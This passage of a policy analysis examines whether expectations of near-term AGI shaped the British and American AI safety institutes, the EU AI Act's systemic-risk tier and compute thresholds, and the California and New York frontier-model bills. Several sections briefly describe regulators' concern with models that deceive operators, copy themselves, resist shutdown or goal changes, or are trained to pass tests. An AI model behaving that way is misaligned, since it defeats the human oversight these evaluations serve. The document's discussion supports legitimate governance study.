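| First agreements on pre-release access | May 2023, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic |
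| Staff | About 100 in May 2026 | A leadership team of seven in April 2024 |
| Funding reported in May 2026 | £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing | About $10 million for the year |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the British figure appears to cover several years. A more useful comparison, from TIME, puts the early British budget at about ten times the American one. The staff figures are from different years and count different things, but they are consistent with the American institute having started very small. Its leadership included Christiano, who became head of AI safety.

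The British institute was larger than the American one, more likely because of differences between the two political systems than because of officials' belief in near-term AGI. If belief had determined the scale, the American institute should have been larger, since the leading companies were mostly American, Biden's officials had heard the same warnings, and the American government had far more money. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can find £100 million for a personal priority, whereas an American president needs Congress to pay for a new institution. Biden could impose a reporting duty on companies without new money, while Sunak chose to spend money and impose no duties. Even in Britain, the safety budget was only about a tenth of the nearly £1 billion that Sunak announced for a supercomputer.

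### What fast progress explains

Britain and the United States would probably have tested AI models even if officials had expected little further progress. The British discussion paper noted that several international standards organisations were already working on AI safety. NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The British government already had the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked on the harms of existing systems, and had recently set up a central team on AI risk. After ChatGPT, ministers would have had good reason to give bodies like these more money to test chatbots for bias, false information and security flaws. The institute also planned to run these tests.

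Testing before release is harder to explain without a forecast of AI progress. If each new model were about as dangerous as the last, a government would lose little by waiting to test it until the public had access. Early access becomes valuable when the next model might be much more dangerous, especially if its developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can then withdraw it. To get this access, British officials asked the companies for their models' weights, but the companies refused. The officials soon found that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately admitted that the request had been a mistake. They also persuaded the companies not to log the tests, since a developer that could see them might train its model to pass. But all of this would make sense even if officials expected only that models would improve substantially in the next year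 or two.

The emphasis on biological, chemical and cyber attacks is harder to attribute solely to belief in near-term AGI. Participants at Bletchley agreed that GPT-4 and similar models already made such attacks slightly easier, so a security agency might have wanted some tests whatever it expected of future models. But Hogarth's team justified the work by what might come next, warning in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that a system approaching human skill at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks. In the same month, September, the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on such risks.

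The institute's plans for loss of control show most clearly that some of the people in charge thought much more autonomous systems were worth preparing for. Officials wanted to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves without help or resist human attempts to intervene. They also considered tracking whether AI could build more powerful AI, which might bring "rapid advancements in a relatively short amount of time". The AI agents of 2023 gave little cause for such tests, since they struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops, according to the discussion paper. The taskforce had already brought in partner organisations to work on deceptive behaviour, according to its second progress report (Hogarth, 2023), which suggests that loss of control was not one of the four priorities simply to keep experts happy.

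The speed of hiring is more ambiguous evidence of belief in near-term AGI. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and Hogarth's team called it a "start-up inside government". The taskforce's research staff tripled between early September and the end of October. Officials may have hurried because they expected dangerous models in 2024, or because they needed something to show at a summit on 1 November. Sunak had set that date, and he had to hold a general election by January 2025. The summit could explain the rush in September and October, but not the decision in April to copy an emergency programme. Ministers may have copied the vaccine programme because it was a recent success.

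### Politics and the wish to lead

Sunak was open about wanting Britain to lead on AI. At a technology conference in June 2023 he said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", and in October he argued that this would attract jobs and investment. His office launched the institute to "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Independent's *AI could 'kill many humans' within two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported that he had taken a "grand plan" for controlling AI to Washington that summer. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) connects Britain's role in AI safety to its 2023 International Technology Strategy, a policy much broader than AGI.

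Sunak also had a domestic political reason to found the institute. The opposition Labour Party wanted to ban companies from developing advanced AI without a licence, and its technology spokeswoman, Lucy Powell, compared this to the rules for medicines and nuclear power. Sunak did not want to "rush to regulate". An institute that tested models but could not block their release let him respond to public concern without placing new burdens on industry. Labour's position suggests that a different government would have been under pressure to act, perhaps more strictly.

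Winning votes is a less convincing motive, because a prime minister who was behind in the polls and thinking only of the next election could have chosen a more popular cause. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the summit a success that voters were unlikely to notice. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* observed that almost any announcement by British ministers at the time met with cynicism.

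The wish to lead explains why Sunak held a summit and insisted on having the world's first institute, but not why he chose extreme risks from future models as the subject. He could have tried to lead on AI in medicine or on rules for existing systems. No other government had yet taken the lead on frontier safety, but it would bring Britain influence only if other countries came to think that the risks mattered. It would therefore appeal mainly to someone who expected AI to keep improving quickly.

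Without that expectation, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce in April 2023, because its stated purpose was to help the country adopt AI. Britain would have been much less likely to put Hogarth in charge, negotiate for unreleased models or hire researchers to study deception. None of those choices required a prediction of AGI within five years, and Sunak, Clifford and Hogarth did not make one in the public statements that accompanied them. In the United States, NIST would probably have expanded its work on AI testing anyway, but a reporting threshold above every existing model and a new institute in the week of the Bletchley summit would have been much less likely.

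## The drafting of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

Britain and the United States founded their institutes within months and left few drafts. The EU took more than three years to negotiate its AI Act, and many of the drafts are public, partly because participants leaked them. Comparing them shows when a rule entered the text and what reason its drafters gave at the time. If a rule was there before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, neither ChatGPT nor the forecasts that followed it can explain why legislators first wanted it.

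The stated reasons for the rules are mostly in recitals, the non-binding paragraphs at the start of an EU law. A recital has to be acceptable to 27 governments and a majority in Parliament, so it tends to contain reasons that nobody objected to. Timing is also limited evidence of motive. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development all appeared within four months, and a rule drafted in the spring of 2023 could be a response to any of them.

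The European Commission proposed the Act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then each adopted a position and negotiated a common text. The Council's presidency rotates every six months, and the government holding it chairs most of the Council's work. Several changes to the Act came from governments holding the presidency.

### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

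The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. Software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk because of what employers would do with it, so its provider would have to document it and check its training data. The proposal had no separate rules for a model that could screen applicants, translate letters and write poems. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* said that the law should address concerns that were already justified or that officials could reasonably anticipate "in the near future". It also called the proposal "future-proof", so the Commission already wanted a lasting law before ChatGPT was released.

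The Council first brought general-purpose AI into the text to exempt it. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed that providers of such systems should have no duties unless someone used the system for a high-risk purpose, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The proposal's examples of general-purpose systems included translation, question answering and image recognition. The Council of the EU's progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), explains that the provider of a general-purpose system might have little or no influence over whether the finished product obeyed the law.

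That exemption would have been hard on smaller companies. A firm with ten employees that built a recruitment tool on a large company's language model would have had to show that the tool complied, although only the large company knew what data had gone into the model. In May 2022 the French presidency reversed the exemption to ensure "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records. The value chain is the series of companies between the developer of a model and the user of a finished product.

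National ambassadors unanimously approved a version of the French idea on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. According to the Council of the EU (2022), some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose ones, but the Commission would have to carry out a consultation and a detailed impact assessment before deciding how to apply them. The lobby group BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach.

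Under the decision rule, these duties had an everyday benefit (O) that could exceed their cost (C) whatever happened with AGI. The Council mentioned "fast evolving" technology, but its examples of general-purpose functions were image and speech recognition. Some duties for general-purpose AI would almost certainly have become law even if officials had expected no further breakthroughs. But the Council's text did not single out the most capable models.

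### The MEPs' letter on "very powerful AI"

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) began to write about AI progress in a different tone after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, twelve MEPs published *A call to action on very powerful AI* in reply to the pause letter. The signatories included almost everyone who would shape Parliament's text, among them Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, and negotiators from the conservative, liberal, socialist and green groups.

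The MEPs wrote that AI had progressed faster and less predictably than policymakers around the world had anticipated. They said "exponential performance improvements over the last year" had made them reconsider their work. They thought a law about specific high-risk uses was no longer enough, so they promised rules for foundation models. They also asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene a world summit, but Rishi Sunak organised the one at Bletchley.

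The letter is good evidence that fast progress had impressed the people drafting the law, but poor evidence that they expected AGI soon. The MEPs did not mention AGI or give a date, and they rejected some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements". But they asked companies to keep control over the evolution of their AI, and warned that inaction could widen the gap between AI's development and people's ability to steer it. The Jerusalem Post quotes a reply to the charge of alarmism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter: "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing."

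Work on foundation models began before the MEPs' letter. A leaked parliamentary draft, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), is dated 14 April, three days before the letter, and already has a recital describing such models as a recent development. The pause letter came three weeks before the draft and could have influenced it, but so could the use of ChatGPT by millions of people.

### Parliament's position of June 2023

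Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position put duties directly on developers of foundation models, even before anyone had built a product on those models. MEPs gave reasons similar to the Council's. They stressed in a recital that other companies could reuse each model in "countless" downstream systems (quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*).

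Another recital concerns fairness to downstream companies, which have no control over how somebody else develops a model and so face an imbalance of power. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) gives this as one reason MEPs acted, but its phrase "the potential impact of a lack of control" could be misread as a fear that AI would escape human control.

Parliament's rules applied to all foundation models, with no compute threshold. If the MEPs who wrote the April letter had mainly wanted to prepare for AGI, they might have been expected to treat the most powerful models more strictly. They may not have done so because they had two months to draft the rules, but the idea of a stricter tier entered the negotiations only in the autumn.

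### Where the systemic-risk tier came from

The earliest known outline of the tier is in a note by the Spanish presidency, dated 17 October 2023. The Council of the EU (2023) proposed additional duties for "very capable" foundation models, which it defined as models that go beyond the current state of the art and that people may not yet fully understand. Officials lacked tools for predicting what a model would be able to do, so they proposed using training compute as a proxy. They suggested setting the threshold at the level they expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the law would cover "the most advanced models of the future" when it took effect.

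This is the clearest forecast in the drafting history. The presidency was writing rules for models that did not yet exist, and it assumed they would be more capable and harder to understand than existing ones. But it was looking only one or two years ahead, and it named dangers that do not require AGI, namely threats to life, to public health, and to democracy through "massive disinformation".

The tier changed considerably in the next seven weeks:

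| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Level expected of the best models of 2024/25 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Automatic threshold for users | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, for widely used systems | 10,000 business users | None |
| Main additional duties | Outside testing for weaknesses, risk assessment, independent checks | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | The November duties plus model evaluation, adversarial testing and energy reporting |

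France, Germany and Italy tried to stop any binding rules for foundation models. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports. The dispute nearly prevented the whole law from being adopted, and its fate remained uncertain until ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, according to Genna (2024) in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

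The three governments could have resisted the rules whether or not they expected AGI soon. France and Germany had start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that were trying to catch up with American companies. A government that doubted AGI could see the rules as a burden without a benefit, while one that expected AGI soon could fear that the rules would leave it dependent on foreign models. The resistance does show that the rules' supporters took a real political risk, because they could have lost the Act. The members of Congress who voted for a Pentagon committee without a budget took no such risk.

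The presidency's next note (Council of the EU, 2023), ten days after the joint paper, was more conciliatory. Officials stressed that the obligations were "very limited" and let companies comply through codes of practice. They also wrote that the Council and Parliament both wanted to distribute responsibilities more fairly. The compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP matched the one in Biden's executive order from four weeks earlier, so the Spanish officials may have taken it from Washington. California and New York later chose the same number for their own laws.

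A week later, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and the negotiators kept that figure in the deal they reached on 8 December. The change made the rule stricter but less dependent on a forecast of AI progress. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new threshold already covered GPT-4, while a threshold of 10^26, like Biden's, would have covered only future models. A legislator who thought AI had peaked could therefore support the lower threshold.

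### The final rules and the compute arithmetic

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of openly released models are exempt from some of these requirements.

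A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harmful things. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The legislators explain that developers should evaluate a model "in particular" before first putting it on the market (*Recital 114*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

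The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A common approximation gives the compute for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

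Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the model, for a total of about six per parameter.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly one thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. To stay below the threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have had to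 stop after about 4.1 trillion tokens, around a quarter of the data.

Training Llama took about 120 times as much compute as training GPT-3. The two were released about four years apart, so compute grew a little over threefold a year, or about tenfold every two years. If training compute for the best models kept growing at that rate, setting the threshold at 10^25 instead of 10^26 brought a given developer into the tier about two years earlier. The real totals are somewhat higher than the formula's estimates because the Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

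### What the recitals assume about progress

The Act does not mention AGI, and its definition of the upper tier does not depend on it. *Recital 111*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That definition would still have covered GPT-4 if progress had stopped in 2023, and it will cover AGI if a company builds it in 2028. Because the definition moves with the technology, legislators who disagreed about timelines could all vote for it.

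The power to change the threshold depends more on a forecast. Legislators wrote in the same recital that the Commission should adjust the "initial" threshold as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. These two developments can call for opposite changes. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations will need only about 10^24 two years later, and will fall outside the presumption unless the Commission lowers the threshold. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so many ordinary companies can afford 10^25 operations, and the Commission may want to raise the threshold to keep the tier for the leading models.

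Officials seem to have expected AI to change gradually. The European Commission's guidance *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024) said that the models in the tier could change as the state of the art advanced and society adapted. It estimated the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros, and said the "handful" of companies concerned might change. A model that is alarming today may be unremarkable once people are used to it, which is closer to the history of most technologies than to the sudden arrival of AGI.

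The list of dangers in recital 110 is the best evidence that officials expected more dramatic advances. It covers help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and problems of control related to "alignment with human intent". According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, which reproduces the final text, it also covers models that copy themselves or train other models. GPT-4 could do little of this, so an official who expected no further progress would have had little reason to include self-replication.

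However, the recital attributes this part of the list to "international approaches", and the G7 countries had published an almost identical list in a code of conduct on 30 October 2023, five weeks before the first draft of the Act to include it. EU officials had taken part in the G7 talks, so some of them may have held the concern strongly. Others could have copied the list because it was ready, seven governments had approved it and it placed no separate duty on anyone. The recital is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the British government's decision to hire researchers to test for the same dangers.

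### The code of practice and the changes of 2025 and 2026

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides more. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants. Companies may use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, or show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all three chapters, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

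Signatories with models in the upper tier must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The recital included loss of control in a long list of risks, and the code made it one of four that every signatory must address. The experts linked it to deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that improve themselves or build other models. They also required companies to estimate when they would first have a model in a higher risk category than any they already had. A company can give the estimate as a range of years or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions.

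These requirements show that near-term dangerous capabilities had become a practical concern for the people who wrote the code. They are much weaker evidence of what legislators thought in December 2023. The experts worked in 2024 and 2025, when models were much more capable, and they included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had warned publicly about loss of control. Because the code asks companies for timelines, the Commission also did not need its own.

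The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

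In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant chiefly to delay the rules for high-risk uses. General-purpose models played a smaller part in the negotiations. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) listed five topics on which its presidency wanted flexibility from governments. They included a six-month transition for marking AI-generated content, and the division of powers between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities when one company makes both a model and the system built on it. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended by 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold and shows no change to the Commission's power to revise it.

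The EU thus delayed much of its original law about uses but not the newer tier for powerful models. The rules for high-risk uses covered far more companies and depended on technical standards that were late, while the systemic-risk rules covered a few large developers and already applied. These differences could explain the delay even if officials had not become more worried about advanced AI than about recruitment software. The original definitions have also proved broad enough to cover new products. The AI Act Service Desk advises that the rules for general-purpose models extend to AI agents, which were barely usable when legislators agreed on the text.

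### Expected progress and the other explanations

ChatGPT's popularity is the most common explanation for the general-purpose rules. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, notes that the first draft lacked them and points to the rapid spread of generative AI. ChatGPT's popularity probably does explain Parliament's rules on foundation models, but the Council had agreed to regulate general-purpose systems before ChatGPT was released.

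Fairness to downstream companies explains that earlier decision well, and much of the final law too. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, analyses the rules as a division of duties among those who develop models, adapt them, build products on them and use those products. The duty to document a model and share information is useful to a recruitment firm whether or not AGI is near. Fairness explains the upper tier poorly, because a small firm needs information about a modest model as much as about the most powerful one.

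The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already required those with at least 45 million users to assess "systemic risks", and the Spanish presidency borrowed both the number and the phrase. Legislators then removed the user threshold as an automatic trigger for the upper tier, made the number of users one of several criteria the Commission can consider, and kept the threshold based on compute. This suggests that capability concerned them more than popularity did, since they would have had good reason to keep the user threshold if they had been worried mainly about the spread of chatbots. Part of the reason may have been practical, because a developer knows how much compute it is using before release but cannot know how many customers it will have.

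The wish for a lasting law is harder to separate from expectations about AI, because a law needs to be future-proof only if the technology is expected to change. Even modest expectations mattered because the EU moved slowly. More than four years passed between the Commission's proposal and the date when the general-purpose rules began to apply. An official who saw a 15% chance each year of a dangerous jump in capabilities would put the chance of at least one over that period at about 50%. That official had good reason to prepare in advance, even if they thought that a jump in any particular year was unlikely and that AGI was decades away.

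Legislators' expectation that AI would keep improving probably determined the form of the upper tier, including its compute threshold and the power to revise it. If they had believed in 2023 that AI would never get much better than GPT-4, they would probably still have passed the transparency and copyright duties, and perhaps additional rules for widely used models. If they had expected steady progress but no AGI before 2060, they would have had reason to write almost the same upper tier. The recital might have omitted self-replication, though even officials who thought it far-fetched had little reason to remove it from a list the G7 had already approved.

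## State bills on frontier models in California and New York

The sponsors of the American state bills on frontier models argued mainly from dangers such as an AI model helping someone attack a power grid. A California legislator in 2024 could fear that the next model might do this without having an opinion about AGI, because a model can be better than most professionals at finding flaws in software and still be unable to run a small shop. A bill could therefore depend on a forecast of AI progress without depending on one of AGI.

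State bills provide several kinds of evidence about what lawmakers assumed. Legislators often begin a bill with findings, which state the facts that make it necessary, and a governor who refuses to sign a bill usually explains why. Neither source is fully reliable, because sponsors write findings to attract votes and governors may have reasons they prefer not to publish. Changes between versions of a bill are harder to fake, because they show which duties the legislature gave up to get a signature.

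### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's executive order. Llama 3.1, which Meta released a month before the final vote, used 38% of that compute. At the usual rate of growth, a comparable model would pass the threshold about a year later, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year.

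The bill addressed "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

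Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, write and publish a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies others had downloaded. The developer would then have to test the model, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

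The bill required developers to take reasonable care, and the attorney general could sue for damages if a violation caused harm. The attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. Developers that published a model's weights also had to consider what others might do with modified copies.

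The legislature's findings contain one forecast, that without proper human control, "future development in artificial intelligence" may have the potential to create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The findings give no date and do not mention AGI. The safety plan had to address a more dramatic possibility, that someone could use a covered model to create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm. A legislator who thought this far-fetched could still vote for the bill, because the clause required developers to add little more than a few pages to the plan.

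### How soon the harms might come

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This argument does not depend on AGI being near. He also argued that legislators had too often waited for a technology to do harm before acting.

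The scientists who supported him were more worried but no more exact about dates. In an open letter in August 2024, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but that the risks were probable and serious enough to justify safety tests. The following month, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote that the most powerful models might "soon" pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. "Soon" probably meant within a few years, but the employees were predicting particular dangerous skills, not AGI.

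Opponents replied that the harms were speculative. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, told Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated ones such as misinformation and deepfakes. Her objection applies more strongly to the clause on autonomous crimes than to the one on cyberattacks. The NotPetya attack caused roughly $10 billion of damage in 2017 without AI, so the only speculative part was whether a model would make such an attack much easier. AI agents have since carried out hacks without human help, which makes Lofgren's objection look weaker than it did in 2024.

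The bill's sponsors outside the legislature may have expected more than is stated in its findings. One sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, joined Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Its sister organisation had published the 2023 declaration that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Without people who took extinction seriously, California might not have had a bill like this in 2024. But the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The 78 legislators who voted for it probably did not all fear extinction.

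People who believed in AGI did not always support the bill either. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI, whose stated purpose is to build AGI, opposed it, as did much of Silicon Valley. Anthropic, which also expected very capable systems soon, asked for amendments that made the bill less strict and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

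### Did Newsom reject the timeline or the method?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by their actual risks. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

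These objections concern the bill's method. Someone who doubted that AI would become dangerous would be unlikely to complain that the bill might miss dangerous small models. Newsom also explicitly rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom came closer to disputing the timing when he wrote that he did not want to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This implies that he thought the bill's supporters had not provided enough evidence of where AI was heading, but not that he had a longer timeline than they did. He wrote that capabilities were continuing "to scale at an impressive pace", and gave no estimate of his own.

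Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been the decisive ones. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, takes just as little account of how people use a model, and puts its heaviest duties on an even smaller group of companies. If the threshold had been the main problem, he should have objected again. The largest difference between the bills is the burden they place on developers, and the veto message mentions the 32 leading AI companies based in California and the danger of curtailing innovation. The state's chamber of commerce had warned of the same danger and thanked him for avoiding it (CalChamber, 2024). Newsom probably believed that dangerous models might come soon, but not strongly enough to impose liability on one of California's most important industries.

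Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, disputed that the cost was high. He wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the bill's safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it, and SB 53 later required almost exactly these steps.

### The working group's argument for acting early

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise California on frontier models. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

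The experts argued that governments need not wait for harm before acting. They said that tests and reasoning can reveal a model's dangers in advance, just as people know a nuclear weapon would be destructive without watching one explode. They were unsure whether the people who warned of the most extreme risks were right, but said that if they were, the consequences of inaction would be extremely severe. Sunak had defended the British institute in much the same way.

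The experts also argued that AI developers know more about their models than any regulator does, just as tobacco companies had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. They therefore recommended disclosure, incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. These measures all help a government find out whether a danger is real, so they appeal to people who disagree about whether it is. Li could lead this work after opposing SB 1047 without having changed her mind about timelines.

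The experts also thought the evidence of danger had grown while they were writing. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Newsom had asked for this kind of evidence.

### SB 53

Wiener's new bill contained key elements of the working group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's analysis *SB 53* shows that Assembly amendments in September 2025 added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff listed Anthropic among the supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. They also noted that the chamber of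 commerce and two other trade groups would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it.

The findings in the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, describe extreme risks more explicitly than SB 1047's findings did. Legislators wrote that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They cited recent "advances in AI model capabilities", whereas SB 1047 had referred only to future development. They also answered one of Newsom's 2024 objections by conceding that models from smaller companies may become dangerous "in the future" and that the state may then need another law.

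The duties are still much lighter. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their models. The state cannot stop them from releasing a model. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

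### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025. The original version was closer to SB 1047 because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had SB 1047's double threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

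In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Like Newsom, she criticised the drafting and did not claim that the danger was remote. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposed amendments as a "complete rewrite", which legislative leaders strengthened only in part. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which the sponsors resisted.

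Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version follows California's law closely, but the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
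|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Harms | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Nearly identical to SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
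| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Could a lawmaker with a twenty-year timeline have voted for them?

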